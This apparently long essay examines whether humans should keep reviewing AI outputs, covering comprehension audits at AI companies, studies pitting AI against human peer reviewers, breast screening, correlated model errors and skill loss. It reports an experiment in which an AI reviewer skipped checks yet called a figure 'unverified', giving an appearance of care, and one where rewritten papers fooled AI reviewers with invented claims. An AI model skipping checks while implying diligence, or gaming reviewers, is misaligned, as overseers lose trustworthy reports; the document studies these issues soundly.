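Bodkin and colleagues propose comprehension audits for companies that develop the most advanced AI. Auditors would directly question the people responsible for a piece of research to test whether they understand it. The auditors would work inside the company for months, with access to its code, experiments and plans, and would examine *contributions*, such as a finished experiment or a change to how a model is trained. A contribution may consist of many pull requests or the work of hundreds of AI agents running at once.

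The auditors choose some contributions at random and others because they are important or because, judging by the records, nobody seems to have looked at them closely. They prepare their questions without telling the team. The team gets enough notice to hold the meeting, but not enough to learn what it should already know. If it doesn't meet in time, the contribution goes on hold until the team meets.

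The meeting resembles the oral examination of a doctoral thesis and might last up to ninety minutes. The team explains what the contribution does, why they designed it that way, what it depends on and how it can fail. They may use software, including AI assistants, to find and display their work, but not to analyse it or produce answers. At least one member must be able to answer questions about each important aspect, so the team can divide up the knowledge.

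The standard varies with the subject. Someone on the team must thoroughly understand the design, how the software behaves and the process that led to it. The team needs only good familiarity with the results and their analysis. Nobody has to explain why a neural network behaves as it does, since experts in general can't either.

The auditors can pass the team, pass it conditionally with a deadline to fix problems, or fail it. A single critical gap in the team's knowledge is enough to fail it. The company must then stop releasing anything that depends on the contribution, including for internal use, until the team has fixed the problem and the auditors have confirmed the fix. After repeated failures, the whole unit loses its permission to release and must withdraw earlier releases. The team can appeal, but the halt stays in place during the appeal. The company may not punish individuals, partly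 because people who fear for their jobs have more reason to cheat.

A modest number of random audits can reveal a widespread problem. If a quarter of all contributions would fail an audit, 17 audits have a 99% chance of finding at least one failure. If only 5% would fail, the company needs 90 audits for the same chance. These figures assume that auditors recognise every failure. If they missed half, the company would need about 35 audits instead of 17.

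Teams might still cram for the meeting or rehearse answers that an AI system wrote. The auditors should expose some of this with follow-up questions, and they can also look for notes and decisions from the time of the work. But the auditors may have reasons to be lenient, particularly if the company chooses and pays them. Like any reviewer, they are also tempted to let an AI system do the reading, so Bodkin and colleagues would have a separate board watch for auditors who rely on AI too heavily.

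The audit makes it risky to approve a change without reading it, because a person who does so will struggle to explain the change. Even the prospect of an audit might help. Bodkin and colleagues cite a 1996 experiment in which people who felt accountable for their decisions checked more and showed less automation bias. But the audit doesn't check whether the work is correct, and passing it doesn't make a team independent reviewers of its own work, since people can fully understand a flawed experiment and still want to release it.

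An insurer could ask its reviewers to explain some of their recent approvals, but it would have to ask soon afterward. A researcher should remember an experiment that took her a month, while a reviewer who handles forty claims a day may forget one by the next morning, even if she read it carefully. Letting reviewers reread the file first would help them remember, but it would also let someone who had never read it prepare an explanation.

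Unlike the payment schemes, the halt gives the employer a reason to want careful reviewers. Suppose an insurer saves $30,000 a month by letting its reviewers approve AI output with little real checking. If an outside auditor has a 10% chance of discovering this each month, and the resulting halt costs $500,000, the expected cost is $50,000 a month, which is more than the insurer saves. This calculation doesn't depend on the AI's error rate, so the deterrent doesn't weaken as the AI improves. But halting a system that is almost always right will look increasingly wasteful, and a company that adopted the rule voluntarily can relax it.

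Nobody has yet tried a comprehension audit at a leading AI company. OpenAI and Anthropic have promised to give outside evaluators access similar to that of employees, but neither promise covers testing what their staff understand. Bodkin and colleagues suggest starting with a pilot in which the company would respond to the auditors' findings without committing to stop any work. This pilot could show whether auditors can tell real understanding from a rehearsed answer, but not whether a company would accept a halt while racing its competitors.

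## Do machine reviewers now do better than well-paid humans?

Bonuses and audits can make people read carefully, but an employer has little reason to pay for careful reading if a machine reads better. Most comparisons of human and machine reviewers don't show whether machines do better than well-paid people, because the human reviewers were volunteers with too much to read. A study from Harvard is a better test, since its reviewers were well paid and had a reason to do the job well.

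### Harvard's paid reviewers

rapidPeer is a service of Harvard's Institute for Quantitative Social Science that gives academics reviews of their draft papers before they submit them to a journal. Experts in the field choose each reviewer from another institution, and neither reviewer nor author knows who the other is. The service pays reviewers well and tells them that a good job will probably bring more paid work, or a chance to submit a paper of their own. It asks them to read the whole paper, write at least a page and a half, and help the author to revise.

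The reviewer's fee doesn't depend on how many errors she finds, and the author rates her review when it arrives. The scheme seems to work, since 88% of the 74 authors who answered a survey rated the review they received as high or very high quality.

*AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best* (King and Worthington, 2026) compares 134 of these human reviews, covering 124 papers from 2019 to 2026, with AI reviews of the same papers. King directs the institute, and Worthington is its director of data science. They believe people wrote all the human reviews, since many predate ChatGPT and their style and quality did not change after its release. Claude Opus 4.8, an Anthropic model, reviewed each paper once with the instructions the human reviewers had received and no other tools, and once with web access and a prompt written for an AI system.

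The main judge was GPT-5.5, a model from OpenAI. An AI system first listed the topics that mattered for each paper, so that a paper without figures would not be judged on figures. GPT-5.5 then compared the reviews on those topics alone. According to Times Higher Education, GPT-5.5 judged the AI review better overall in every pair. The AI reviews also averaged higher ratings in all seven areas, including methods, theory and sources. King and Worthington report that the AI reviews cited no invented sources and made incorrect claims at about a third of the human rate.

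Three former editors of leading journals then compared 10 randomly chosen pairs, and preferred the AI review 87% of the time. If each editor judged all 10 pairs, that is 26 of 30 verdicts, and at least two of the three editors preferred the AI review on at least eight papers. The preference is clear, but ten papers are too few to show whether editors would choose the AI review over rapidPeer's human review about 90% of the time or only 60% to 70%.

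King told Times Higher Education that he and Worthington had expected to find a good justification for human reviewing. Instead, he said, "we're going to have to pivot what the organisation does". The result damages a service that their own institute runs, so they had no obvious motive to exaggerate it. It is also bad news for anyone who hopes better pay will save human review, because rapidPeer's reviewers weren't slacking and their jobs are still in doubt.

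### What the judges could see

King and Worthington cite research showing that an AI judge may favour AI text, and they tested for this by rewriting the human reviews in the AI's style. They also checked each review's claims against the manuscript, because a fluent but generic review can earn a high score. They report that the AI reviews did better than the human ones in every analysis.

The political scientist Musgrave complains that the paper has no test to separate form from substance. The rewriting is such a test, but it changes only the wording. Li (2026), in *Is AI review better than human review?*, raises the deeper objection that AI models reason in similar ways. If GPT-5.5 and Claude identify the same kinds of problem, GPT-5.5 may give a review a higher score for making points that GPT-5.5 would have made, and no change of style would remove that advantage. The editors' verdict covers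 only 10 papers, but it avoids this problem, so it is better evidence than the AI judge's perfect score.

Li points out that the editors had not read the papers as closely as an author or a dedicated reviewer would, so they couldn't really assess the scientific depth of the reviews. Musgrave says that the judges did not have the papers at all. Someone who hasn't studied a paper can see that a review is clear, specific and thorough, but will struggle to tell whether its main criticism is right. The check for incorrect claims only partly answers this objection, because a review can be free of mistakes and still miss a fatal flaw in the paper.

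Writing helpful comments is also different from making a sound decision about whether to publish. rapidPeer tells its reviewers not to focus on whether a paper suits a particular journal or meets a particular standard. The study therefore compares how well people and machines help authors, not which of them would more often reject a bad paper. Musgrave argues that the best human reviews pick out the few points that matter and grapple with them, while King and Worthington's criteria reward coverage. An insurer would care about the same difference, since it needs to decide whether to pay a claim, and nine well-written remarks about the file may not be enough to settle that.

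King and Worthington suggest that some journals could stop using human reviewers by default. An author would submit the paper with an AI review, written with the journal's official prompt, and a reply to that review. The editor could run a second AI review with a private prompt, and would ask for a human review only if one seemed necessary. But King and Worthington did not measure whether authors' later revisions improved the papers, or how science as a whole would change if journals switched to AI reviewers, whose judgements may be more alike than those of humans.

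Musgrave tried something like this on King and Worthington's own paper, using Claude Opus 5.5, a newer model than either of theirs. According to its critical report, they had overstated their conclusions. He found the process fairly satisfactory but still rejects machine judgement as a substitute for human judgement. He admits, though, that the economic argument is hard to resist. He guesses that rapidPeer costs hundreds to thousands of dollars per submission, while an AI review costs cents.

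At that price an organisation can run the AI review anyway, so the human reviewer is worth only what she adds to it. Suppose a paper has ten serious weaknesses, and the machine finds eight and the human finds five. If the machine also found all five of hers, she adds nothing. If her five include the two it missed, together they find all ten, even though she would lose any head-to-head contest. Asking judges which review is better can't distinguish these cases.

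### AI reviews at a large conference

AAAI-26, a major AI research conference, gives some evidence of how much human and machine reviews overlap. It received more than 30,000 submissions, about twice as many as the year before, and nearly tripled its reviewing committee to over 28,000 people. In *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale*, Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues (2026) describe giving each of the 22,977 papers that reached full review one clearly labelled AI review, alongside at least two human ones. The AI reviews contained no scores or recommendations and replaced no human reviewer.

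The system examined each paper in five stages: story, presentation, experiments, correctness and significance. It could run code to test the mathematics and could search the web for related work. It then checked its draft review for unsupported claims before writing the final version. Reviewing the whole batch took less than a day and cost under $1 per paper. OpenAI donated credits to cover the cost.

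Biswas and colleagues received 5,834 survey responses from authors and committee members, who rated reviews on a five-point scale. AI reviews scored higher than human reviews on six of nine criteria. Their biggest lead, 0.67 points, was in identifying technical errors, and they also did better at raising points that the respondent had not considered. On the other three criteria, respondents thought AI reviews were more likely to overemphasise minor issues, make technical errors of their own and, by a slight margin, give unhelpful suggestions. Respondents chose whether to answer and knew which reviews came from the AI system, so enthusiasts and opponents may both have had too much influence on the averages.

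About 47% of committee members agreed that the AI review had found concerns a human reviewer would have had difficulty catching, and 21% disagreed. But 49% agreed that it had overlooked points a human reviewer would probably have caught, and 14% disagreed. If those 49% are right, a person can still add something after the AI review, at least with the AI systems of late 2025.

The AI reviews seem to have judged novelty and significance poorly, which was the most common complaint in the written comments about the pilot. The researchers found the same weakness when they planted 783 errors in copies of published papers. The system caught 64% of the errors, compared with 43% for a single prompt. It caught 76% of those that affected a paper's correctness, but only 45% of those that affected its significance. No person reviewed these altered papers, so the test can't show whether people would have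 done better.

Only 14% of committee members said the AI review had changed their evaluation of the paper. Perhaps the AI reviews were more useful for improving papers than for deciding whether to accept them, which would also explain why authors liked the AI reviews more than the committee did. But Biswas and colleagues don't report how often one human review changes another reviewer's mind, which may also be rare.

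The survey and the Harvard study differ on accuracy. AAAI respondents thought the AI reviews were more likely than human ones to contain technical errors, while King and Worthington counted far fewer incorrect claims in their AI reviews than in the human ones. The conference ran its system between August and November 2025, so King and Worthington's newer model may account for the difference. It may also be that authors are quick to spot mistakes when they know a machine wrote the review.

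### Conflicting results from journals

Studies comparing human and AI reviews at journals have had conflicting results. King and Worthington cite a study of 119 articles in the medical journal *BMJ Open*, where the human reviewers raised more detailed and more varied substantive points than ChatGPT did. They cite another of 40 manuscripts at a cardiology journal, where two editors who did not know which reviews were AI-written rated those by Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini above the human ones on five of seven criteria. The studies used different journals, models and measures of quality, any of which could explain the conflict.

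Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University (CMU) set a harder standard by comparing AI reviews with the best human review of each paper. GPT-5.2, an earlier OpenAI model than King and Worthington's judge, matched or beat the top-rated human on 48.6% of papers. An editor who could always find the top reviewer would therefore have had a reason to keep that person. But editors rarely know in advance who the top reviewer will be, and more than half the time they would pay for a review that was second-best or worse.

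Li concludes that people generally prefer human reviews in studies that ask authors or reviewers rather than another AI system. He cites a study in which authors rated human reviews higher on everything except clarity and politeness. But in the AAAI survey, which he praises for its size, authors preferred the AI reviews on most criteria. His better point is that AAAI authors did not have to answer the AI reviews point by point, as they would at many journals. Li has seen an AI system produce more than 30 bullet points on a paper he was reviewing. An author who had to answer all of them might rate the thoroughness of AI reviews less generously, and Li found no study that tested AI reviews under those conditions.

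### Planted errors in clinical trials

Counting the errors that each reviewer finds avoids some of these arguments about taste. A team led by Ruslan Rust of the University of Southern California gave 15 language models reports of clinical trials that contained deliberate methodological errors, such as a flawed procedure for assigning patients to groups. The human results came from a 2008 experiment in which 607 reviewers read three such reports and found about 27% of the errors, according to Geekweek Interia's *AI sprawdziła badania medyczne. Ludzie przestali być potrzebni?* Claude Opus 5.5, the best model, found 96% in the same texts, and the weakest found more than half.

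The models might have seen the old reports during training, so the researchers planted the same 14 types of error in trials published in 2026. On these 58 papers the best result rose to 99%, which suggests that memory does not explain the models' performance. Гоменюк (2026) reports in *Большие языковые модели лучше людей обнаружили методологические ошибки в клинических исследованиях* that two other Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Opus 5, graded the reviews against a fixed answer key, with the reviewers' identities hidden. Grading against a fixed key leaves a judge less room to favour AI writing than choosing the better review does. The average review took between 1.4 and 16.3 minutes, depending on the model.

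The human figure is probably too low. Nobody had told the 2008 reviewers that the papers contained planted errors or asked them to list every mistake, and many may have stopped once they found a reason to reject. A reviewer who rejected a paper with ten errors after spotting one would have made the right decision but found only 10% of the errors. The computer scientist Nihar Shah called the comparison slightly unfair because a language model doesn't stop early in this way. Nobody knows what the same reviewers would have found if paid for a complete list.

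Even so, only a very large correction would close the gap between 27% and 96%. The 96% figure also matters for the replacement rule. If the machine reviewer in the insurer's earlier example caught 96% of the errors instead of 60%, fewer than one error per 1,000 claims would reach the human reviewer. The smallest loss per error that justifies her $30 check would rise from about $5,360 to about $53,600.

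That calculation assumes a machine can find the insurer's errors as easily as the planted ones, which is doubtful. Every planted error was visible in the text. Li says such a test has little in common with ordinary reviewing in the life sciences, and Гоменюк notes that an error in an article need not mean the research itself was flawed. Conversely, a well-written report can describe a trial that went badly. Insurance claims that depend on facts outside the file have the same problem.

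### The second reader in breast screening

Breast screening reveals some errors that every reader missed, which peer review seldom does, because an overlooked cancer may cause symptoms before the next appointment. Doctors call a cancer that appears between screenings an interval cancer. Screening also has an established form of independent verification, in which two radiologists read each mammogram. European guidelines recommend this double reading, but according to *Viewpoint on the Consequences and Mitigation of Cognitive Bias*, several countries have too few radiologists to sustain it easily.

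The MASAI trial in Sweden tested whether AI could take over part of the second reader's job. The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening* reports that researchers randomly assigned 105,915 women to AI-supported or standard reading between April 2021 and December 2022. In the AI group, software gave each mammogram a risk score and, according to Lund University, marked suspicious areas for the radiologists. One radiologist read mammograms with a low or intermediate score, and two read those with a high score. In the standard group, two radiologists read every mammogram without AI.

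The latest results are from *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026), which appeared in *The Lancet* in January. The table combines them with the detection and workload figures from *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, an expert panel's position paper. Sensitivity is the share of cancers that screening caught, and specificity is the share of healthy women it correctly cleared.

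| | Two radiologists, no AI | AI-supported reading |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found per 1,000 women | 5.0 | 6.4 |
| Sensitivity | 73.8% | about 80.5% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Interval cancers | – | 12% fewer (could be chance) |
| Radiologists' reading workload | – | 44% lower |

Reading 1,000 mammograms twice takes 2,000 readings, so a 44% cut leaves about 1,120. Only about one mammogram in eight therefore had a second human reader. The trial tested whether interval cancers would rise by more than a preset margin, and they did not. Removing most of the second readings saved a lot of specialist time, with no sign that radiologists missed more cancers.

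The benefit of finding the extra cancers is less certain. The sensitivity figures imply about 1.8 interval cancers per 1,000 women after standard reading. A 12% fall from that is only about 0.2 per 1,000, while AI-supported reading found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000, so most of the additional cancers would not have caused symptoms before the next screening. The expert panel notes that most were small and invasive and had not spread to the lymph nodes, and takes this as a sign of real benefit. But some might never have harmed the patient, and only longer follow-up can show how many.

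MASAI kept at least one radiologist on every mammogram, so it doesn't show that a machine can do the job alone. Its results also don't separate the effect of sorting the mammograms from the effect of marking them, and seeing the marks first made the remaining reader less independent. In ScreenTrustCAD, described in *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, two radiologists read each mammogram without seeing the AI's result. A high AI score could send a case to their joint discussion even if neither had selected it. This worked better than conventional reading but still used both radiologists. A health service can use AI to find more cancers or to employ fewer readers, and where radiologists are scarce, the second option will be hard to refuse.

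### When an AI reviewer skips the check

In all of these comparisons, the AI system was set up to examine every item fully, but an organisation that runs millions of checks may tell its AI reviewers to use fewer resources. Lijo (2026) tested the effect of such an instruction in *Counting the Bandages*. Claude Sonnet 5.5 reviewed short AI-written briefs, each containing nine financial figures for three companies. Lijo planted one wrong figure in some of the briefs. The reviewer could look up lines from the companies' official filings one at a time, and nine lookups were enough to check every figure.

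The prompt set the time for a lookup at 3 minutes and the time lost to a missed error at 10 hours, and it included how often the briefs were wrong. A full check took 27 minutes, so it was worth doing only if more than 4.5% of briefs contained an error.

| Error rate in the prompt | Expected loss without a check | What the AI reviewer did |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 12 minutes | Checked nothing in about three of four reviews |
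| 5% | 30 minutes | Checked every line in 54% of reviews |
| 10% or more | 60 minutes or more | Checked every line in all reviews |

In almost every review, the reviewer checked either nothing or everything, with a jump between the two similar to the one in Huang and colleagues' model of delegation. At 2%, skipping a full check was also the sensible choice, since it would have taken 27 minutes and saved only 12.

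The AI reviewer missed errors when its prompt understated how common they were. Lijo planted errors in 30% of a set of 40 briefs but stated the rate as 3%. The reviewer looked nothing up in 29 of the 40 reviews, and 9 briefs went out with a wrong figure. When the prompt gave the true rate, it checked at least one line in every brief and missed nothing. In this part of the test, it corrected the error every time it looked up a line that exposed it, and missed errors only when it didn't check those lines, as an inattentive human reviewer would.

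Warning the AI reviewer to treat the stated 3% rate as unverified barely helped. In 26 of 40 reviews, it described the rate as unverified and then checked nothing. An organisation that read only those reviews might have taken the remark as a sign of care.

The result is only a partial parallel to human reviewers. The AI reviewer skipped checks because Lijo had written a cost into its prompt, whereas people skip checks because checking takes effort, which an employer can't remove. An insurer could probably fix the AI's problem by deleting that cost from the prompt or by writing software that forces all nine lookups. But it would then pay for the extra computing on every claim, which gives it some reason to bring the limit back as errors become rare.

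Lijo tested one model on one task, with planted errors and only 40 briefs in the main comparison, and he says the experiment shows nothing directly about people. It does show that an AI reviewer can catch nearly every error when it checks and still let errors through because of what someone told it about the work. Other models might ignore stated prices or respond to them more gradually.

The AI system that drafted the briefs made no errors of its own in 140 attempts, so reviewing them was a waste of money at these prices. But Lijo could conclude this only because he had checked all 140 against the filings. He calculates that an organisation needs about 67 independently checked, error-free briefs to be 95% confident that the error rate is below 4.5%. The AI reviewer's reports can't replace these checks because, like a tired human reviewer's, they include only the errors it found.

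## What reasons remain for paying humans to judge AI outputs?

King and Worthington's AI reviews beat those of well-paid academics, so we can't justify paying people on the grounds that they review better on average. Other arguments for human review could hold even if AI is the better reviewer. Some are about the quality of the checking, such as which errors the AI misses and who finds out how often it fails. Others are about what people lose when nobody needs their judgement.

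### Errors that the first check misses

Suppose the insurer's AI system makes 20 errors in 1,000 claims and its machine reviewer catches 12. A second machine reviewer would catch 14 of the 20 on its own, but those include all 12 that the first caught, so adding it catches only 2 more. A human reviewer would catch only 10 on her own. Whether she catches an error is unrelated to whether the first machine did, so she finds half of the 12 errors it caught and half of the 8 it missed. Adding her therefore catches 4 more errors, twice as many as adding the second machine, even though she is less accurate.

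She is also far more expensive. At $30 per claim, the insurer pays $7,500 for each of the 4 errors she finds, while a second machine at $1 per claim finds 2 errors for $500 each. A sensible insurer would therefore buy the second machine first. That leaves 6 errors. She would find 3 of them at $10,000 each, so she is worth paying only on claims where an undetected error would cost more than that.

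Different AI models often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined how 71 models answered 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. Wrong answers matched more often between models from the same company, and also between more accurate models, even from different companies. As models improve, a second model may therefore have fewer errors to catch but be less likely to catch them.

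Having many models vote doesn't solve the problem. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one of the 15 had the right answer on 98.4% of questions, but the right answer was often outvoted.

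Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how much independence such a panel loses. Nine models from seven developers judged whether one sentence followed from another, and Kohli compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. If *k* judges make errors with an average correlation of *r*, they are worth

*k* ÷ (1 + (*k* − 1) × *r*)

independent judges. With nine judges and a correlation of 0.39, that is about 2.2. Adding more models with the same correlation could never raise the figure above 2.6. The panel was right 72% of the time, whereas nine independent judges with the same individual weaknesses would have been right about 94% of the time. Even when all nine models agreed, they were wrong on 9% of the items.

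### Mixing models, and the errors people share

An employer could choose models that differ from one another. Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, found that 32 models were still worth only about two independent votes by a measure like Kohli's. But the researchers could improve small panels by replacing at most two members, which made the panels' errors 25% to 56% more varied and raised their accuracy by 0.1 to 1.1 percentage points. The new members ranked between 15th and 32nd for individual accuracy, and they replaced models from the top six. So a weaker but different machine can do some of what the human reviewer does in the insurer's example. Still, the researchers could identify useful replacements only because they had human labels to compare the models with.

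People share errors too. Kohli estimates that ten human annotators were equivalent to between 4.0 and 5.8 independent judges, which is better than the machines. The human figure is probably too high, because Kohli counted whatever most of the human annotators chose as the correct answer. If most of them made the same mistake, it would count as correct, and any model that avoided it would be marked wrong.

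Forecasting allows a fairer comparison because outcomes show which forecasts were right. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of three models on 568 forecasts, and cites 0.1 to 0.3 as typical for human forecasters. The human figure comes from earlier research on other questions, so the size of the gap is uncertain. Many of the models in these studies are also at least a generation old. Newer models make fewer errors, but Kim and colleagues' results don't suggest that the remaining errors will be less alike.

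### Similar reviews and easy targets

Reviewing a paper is more open-ended than choosing from a list of answers, so AI reviewers have more room to differ. In *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation*, Baumann, Pei and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI reviewers do differ. They had GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 review 60 papers submitted to ICLR 2026, a large AI conference, and compared the AI reviews with the conference's human reviews. On their similarity measure, 1 means that two texts are identical.

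| | Human reviewers | AI reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity between reviews of the same paper | 0.811 | 0.882 |
| Similarity between reviews of different papers | 0.470 | 0.646 (GPT), 0.553 (Claude) |
| Correlation between reviewers' scores | 0.14 | 0.49 |
| Average score out of 10 | 4.3 | 7.3 (GPT), 6.1 (Claude) |

Claude used the phrase "how does the method handle" in its reviews of 21.7% of the papers, while the most common phrases in the conference's own reviews appeared for fewer than 1%. AI scores correlated at only 0.15 with human scores, so a person disagrees with an AI reviewer about as much as with another person.

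The similarity measure captures wording as well as substance, and the AI reviewers all had the same instructions, which would make their reviews more alike. In a larger comparison, Baumann and colleagues used a detector to separate AI-written reviews from the rest of the 75,800 submitted to the conference. The AI-written reviews were only slightly more alike across papers, with a similarity of 0.486 compared with 0.467 for the rest.

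Disagreement is valuable only if it reflects more than noise, since someone who scored papers at random would disagree with everyone. There is some evidence that the human scores contained more than noise, because they predicted the conference's decisions better than the AI scores did. Given one accepted and one rejected paper, the average human score was higher for the accepted one about 82% of the time, compared with about 71% for the average AI score. But the human scores had a built-in advantage, because the people who made those decisions could see the scores, and a typical paper probably had more human reviews than AI ones.

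The second half of the study is more worrying for anyone who relies on machines alone. Baumann and colleagues gave a language model each paper with its AI review and told it to rewrite the text to earn a higher score, without new experiments. This cost about 25 cents per paper. Across 24 combinations of instructions, rewriting models and reviewing models, scores rose by an average of 0.45 points on the ten-point scale. The rewrites added cautious words such as "may" and emphatic ones such as "robust". Most of the changes that went further were invented interpretations the experiments did not support.

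Clearer writing might deserve a slightly higher score. People may also fall for confident prose, though the experiment didn't test this. Baumann and colleagues reply that fooling one human reviewer doesn't help with the next, whereas the same rewriting methods raised scores from all three AI reviewers. A repair firm that found wording that got a bill past the insurer's machine could reuse it on every claim. Unpredictable human checks would make this riskier for the firm, even if they covered only a few claims.

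### Finding out whether the machine is right

An insurer that relies on machine reviewers needs to know how often they fail, and using another machine to measure this distorts the result. Kim and colleagues found that AI judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, because they marked shared mistakes as correct. They also underrated more accurate models. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) prove in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* that, on questions with two possible answers, a judge ranks models in exactly the wrong order if every model is right wherever the judge is right. This happens because a model loses a mark each time it avoids one of the judge's mistakes.

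Human judgements can correct the distortion. The machine judges all the decisions, people judge a random sample, and the insurer subtracts the average difference between their ratings on that sample from the machine's overall score. For example, if the machine rates 99% of all decisions as sound, but its rating on the sample is two percentage points higher than people's, the corrected estimate is 97%. Dorner and colleagues show that when the judge is no more accurate than the system it judges, no such method can reduce the number of human judgements needed by more than half. In their experiments, larger reductions were rare and appeared only when leading models judged much weaker ones.

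The insurer still doesn't need a person to look at every claim. If 0.8% of claims are wrong after machine review, the insurer can estimate that rate to within half a percentage point by having people check about 1,200 randomly chosen claims, whether it handles 100,000 claims a year or ten million. Researchers are trying to reduce the number of human checks further. In *Smarter Sampling for LLM Judges*, Unell, Dullerud and colleagues accept that people must gauge how well an AI judge performs, but ask how few human annotations would be enough.

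The reviews in a small sample have to be accurate, however. A reviewer who misses half the errors will report half the true error rate, so the insurer should spend far more on these reviews than on ordinary ones. It might pay three people $60 each to examine a claim separately, without seeing the AI's decision. For 1,200 claims that costs $216,000, or about 22 cents per claim for an insurer with a million claims. The insurer would have to repeat the review when it changed its AI system or began to receive different kinds of claim.

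Organisations will also be tempted to automate the human scoring used to test AI judges. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) tests AI judges on 54 sets of code, but human experts scored only 15 of them. A model calibrated against their scores scored the other 39, which the paper calls "a real weakness".

Some reference judgements don't need a human opinion, as when a program crashes or a cancer that both readers of a scan missed later causes symptoms. But where the right answer depends on what people value, such as whether a comment is offensive, human opinion is the standard, and a better machine can only predict that opinion more accurately.

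### Someone to answer for the decision

If an insurer refuses a claim, the claimant may want to talk to someone who can explain and change the decision, and who would face consequences for carelessness. Dougherty and Kiesler (2026), in *A Vision for the Future of an AI-Integrated Research Ecosystem*, apply similar reasoning to academic reviewing. They would let software verify references, but they regard judgement as "a deeply human and social process" because others can contest it and hold the reviewer to account. This is their opinion, based on their experience as reviewers and editors. Accountable people can still be inconsistent, and they cite an experiment at the AI conference NeurIPS in which separate committees disagreed about 43 of 166 papers.

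A machine can do part of this job by giving reasons for a refusal and reconsidering when the claimant sends new evidence. If anything, the rewriting experiment suggests that AI reviewers are too easy to persuade. Nobody can usefully punish a machine, but a court can fine the insurer, which then has a reason to repair or replace the machine.

An insurer may treat occasional fines as a cost of doing business, but a named reviewer who has to defend a refusal to the claimant has a more personal reason to get that case right. If the reviewer can also make exceptions to the usual rule, the claimant can argue that the rule doesn't fit their situation. Some laws already give people a right to a human decision in certain cases.

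But a human signature can protect the insurer instead of the claimant. Suppose one reviewer has to sign 400 AI decisions in an eight-hour day, which gives her 72 seconds for each. When a decision turns out badly, the insurer can make her the scapegoat for an error she had no time to find, while the managers who set the quota escape blame. Punishing her won't prevent the next error, because her replacement will have the same 72 seconds.

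The argument for accountability therefore applies only to reviewers who have what Sterz and colleagues require, including the power to stop the action and the information to understand it. They also need time. If a proper review takes ten minutes, one person can answer for at most 48 claims in an eight-hour day, and the insurer would need nine people to cover all 400 claims. If the insurer instead reviews only disputed decisions, and 20 claimants a day dispute theirs, one reviewer can spend 24 minutes on each.

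Reviewing only disputed decisions misses wrongful refusals that go unchallenged because some claimants never learn the refusal was wrong and others lack the time or confidence to dispute it. The insurer could estimate how common these are by reviewing a random sample of undisputed refusals.

### Keeping the ability to review

People can hear appeals and provide reference judgements only if they know the work well enough to recognise a mistake. Catalini and colleagues predict that people will get less practice as firms automate junior work. Shen and Tamkin (2026) tested a small part of this worry in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*. They gave 52 software developers up to 35 minutes to complete two programming tasks with Trio, a code library that was new to them. Half could use an AI assistant that could write the whole solution. Everyone then took a quiz on Trio without AI.

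The developers with AI averaged 50%, compared with 67% for those without it. They finished about two minutes sooner, a difference that could easily be due to chance. According to Anthropic, where Tamkin works, the gap in scores was largest on questions about finding and diagnosing errors, the skills a reviewer needs. The developers without AI ran into more errors and had to fix them unaided, and the researchers think this is how they learned.

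The way people used the assistant seemed to matter a great deal.

| Use of the AI assistant | Developers | Average time | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relied on it to find and fix errors | 4 | 31 minutes | 24% |
| Began with questions, then handed over the coding | 4 | 22 minutes | 35% |
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 minutes | 39% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 minutes | 65% |
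| Asked for code with explanations | 3 | 24 minutes | 68% |
| Had it write code, then asked questions about it | 2 | 24 minutes | 86% |

These groups are tiny, and the developers chose how to use the assistant, so those who scored well may have been more curious or more able to begin with. The quiz came straight after the tasks, so it is weak evidence about skills months later. The experiment studied people learning to write code and didn't test whether experienced reviewers lose their skills when they stop reviewing.

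Fan (2026), in *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation*, argues that existing data can't settle whether AI erodes skills across the population. Records of AI use show people applying expertise they already have, but not whether they are gaining any. Controlled experiments measure learning more directly, but only in narrow groups, and the results vary with how people use the AI.

An insurer can't wait for a definite answer if rebuilding lost expertise would take years, but it can protect itself at low cost. Suppose it handles 500,000 claims a year and wants to keep 20 capable reviewers, each of whom needs to work through 200 claims a year without AI. That is 4,000 claims, or 0.8% of the total. These could be closed claims with known outcomes, which would give the reviewers feedback and put no claimant at risk. Paying people to approve AI decisions all day would cost far more and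 probably teach them less. The practice is worth paying for only if the insurer needs the skill, for example to judge appeals or take over when the AI fails.

### Influence and income

The broadest argument comes from *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), in which Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue that institutions serve people partly because they depend on them. Governments need taxpayers and soldiers, and companies need workers and customers. If AI systems can replace people in these roles, institutions will have less reason to look after human interests. Votes and consumer choices may also matter less as people lose economic and political power. These losses could reinforce each other, for example if companies that need fewer workers use their wealth to influence laws and culture. Kulveit and colleagues think people could permanently lose their influence even if no AI system deliberately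 seizes power.

Their argument is about society as a whole, but it gives a possible reason to pay for human review. An organisation that can't act without human approval has to keep its reviewers informed and willing to cooperate. If they all refuse to approve something, the organisation has to stop or persuade them. Reviewing also gives people an income at a time when other work may be disappearing.

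Paying people to do unnecessary review is a wasteful way to support their incomes. Suppose an insurer spends $3 million a year on 100,000 human checks that take half an hour each and prevent no losses. If the government instead raised $3 million in tax and gave it to the reviewers, they would have the same income and 50,000 more hours of free time. The money could also go to people who need it more than claims reviewers do.

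Kulveit and colleagues' reasoning suggests the reply that a direct payment provides income without influence. People who live on transfers depend on a government that may no longer need them, whereas reviewers can withhold their approval. But refusing approval gives them influence only if the organisation can't proceed without it. If the checks add nothing, the insurer will want to bypass its reviewers, who will have power only as long as some rule prevents this. That rule would need political support, much as the transfer would.

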